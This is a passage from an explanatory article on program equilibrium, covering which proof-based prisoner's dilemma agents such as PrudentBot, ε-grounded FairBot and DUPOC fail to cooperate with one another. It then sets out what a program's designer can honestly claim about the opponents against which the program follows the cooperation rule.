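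These results are for idealized proof-based programs, with no limits on proof length. Critch and colleagues have results for DUPOC and CIMCIC with such limits. Barasz and colleagues expected limited versions of all their agents to work, but Critch and colleagues considered it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to prove this. They listed whether a limited PrudentBot exists as an open problem.

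### Pairings that fail

CliqueBot defects against all four because their text differs from its own. The three proof-based programs defect in return, and the ε-grounded FairBot defects with probability 1 − ε.

PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot also fail to cooperate if θ is too high. Suppose θ is 0.95 and ε is 0.1. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 0.9, which is below PrudentBot's threshold, so PrudentBot defects. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability 0.1. PrudentBot's expected payoff is 1.3 and the ε-grounded FairBot's is 0.9, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

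Lowering θ to 0.9 fixes this pairing, but PrudentBot's owner has to choose θ without knowing the other player's ε. A lower θ allows more values of ε, but also allows opponents that cooperate more often with DefectBot. To cooperate with an ε-grounded FairBot whose ε is 2/3, PrudentBot needs a θ of at most 1/3. At θ = 0, its second condition has no effect, so PrudentBot behaves like DUPOC.

Oesterheld's theorem is consistent with the impossibility result because it covers only the ten pairings among these four programs. The impossibility result is that every total program breaks the rule against some opponent, but that opponent doesn't have to be one of the four. DUPOC(k), for example, breaks the rule against its own contrarian and against CUPOD(k), neither of which is in the group.

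### What a designer can claim

The designer of a total program can't claim that it follows the rule against every opponent, but can name a class of opponents for which it does and say which kind of error it might make outside that class. For M, the claim could be:

*M follows the rule against every deterministic opponent that answers within N steps when it plays M. Against other deterministic opponents, M may miss cooperators, but it never cooperates with a defector.*

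Both parts follow from M's code if its proof system is sound. An opponent in the class that cooperates passes the simulation test, so M cooperates. Any deterministic opponent that defects fails all three tests, so M defects.

The class has to be described independently of M's decisions. Otherwise the claim could be true of almost any program. Even DefectBot follows the rule against every opponent that defects against it. Cooper and colleagues give a more useful description in their work on simulation with shared random numbers. They prove that their programs halt with probability 1 even when one player submits a different program, provided that program meets certain conditions, such as not simulating itself and directly starting only finitely many simulations.

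A clear description also helps people who write other programs. Critch and colleagues observe that DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify its opponent's cooperation, so programmers who write "spaghetti code" may miss out on its cooperation even if their programs are cooperative. If M's designer publishes N, other programmers know how quickly their programs must answer. The designer has to check the claim again after every change to M, since an opponent that answered the old version in time may take longer with the new one.

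A designer who would rather cooperate with some defectors than miss any cooperators can reverse the tests, as in CUPOD. The resulting program will cooperate with at least one program that defects against it.

A program can also use sound tests of both kinds. They never contradict each other, because a deterministic opponent takes only one action against the program. The default action then matters only when no test gives a result, which always happens against the program's own contrarian.
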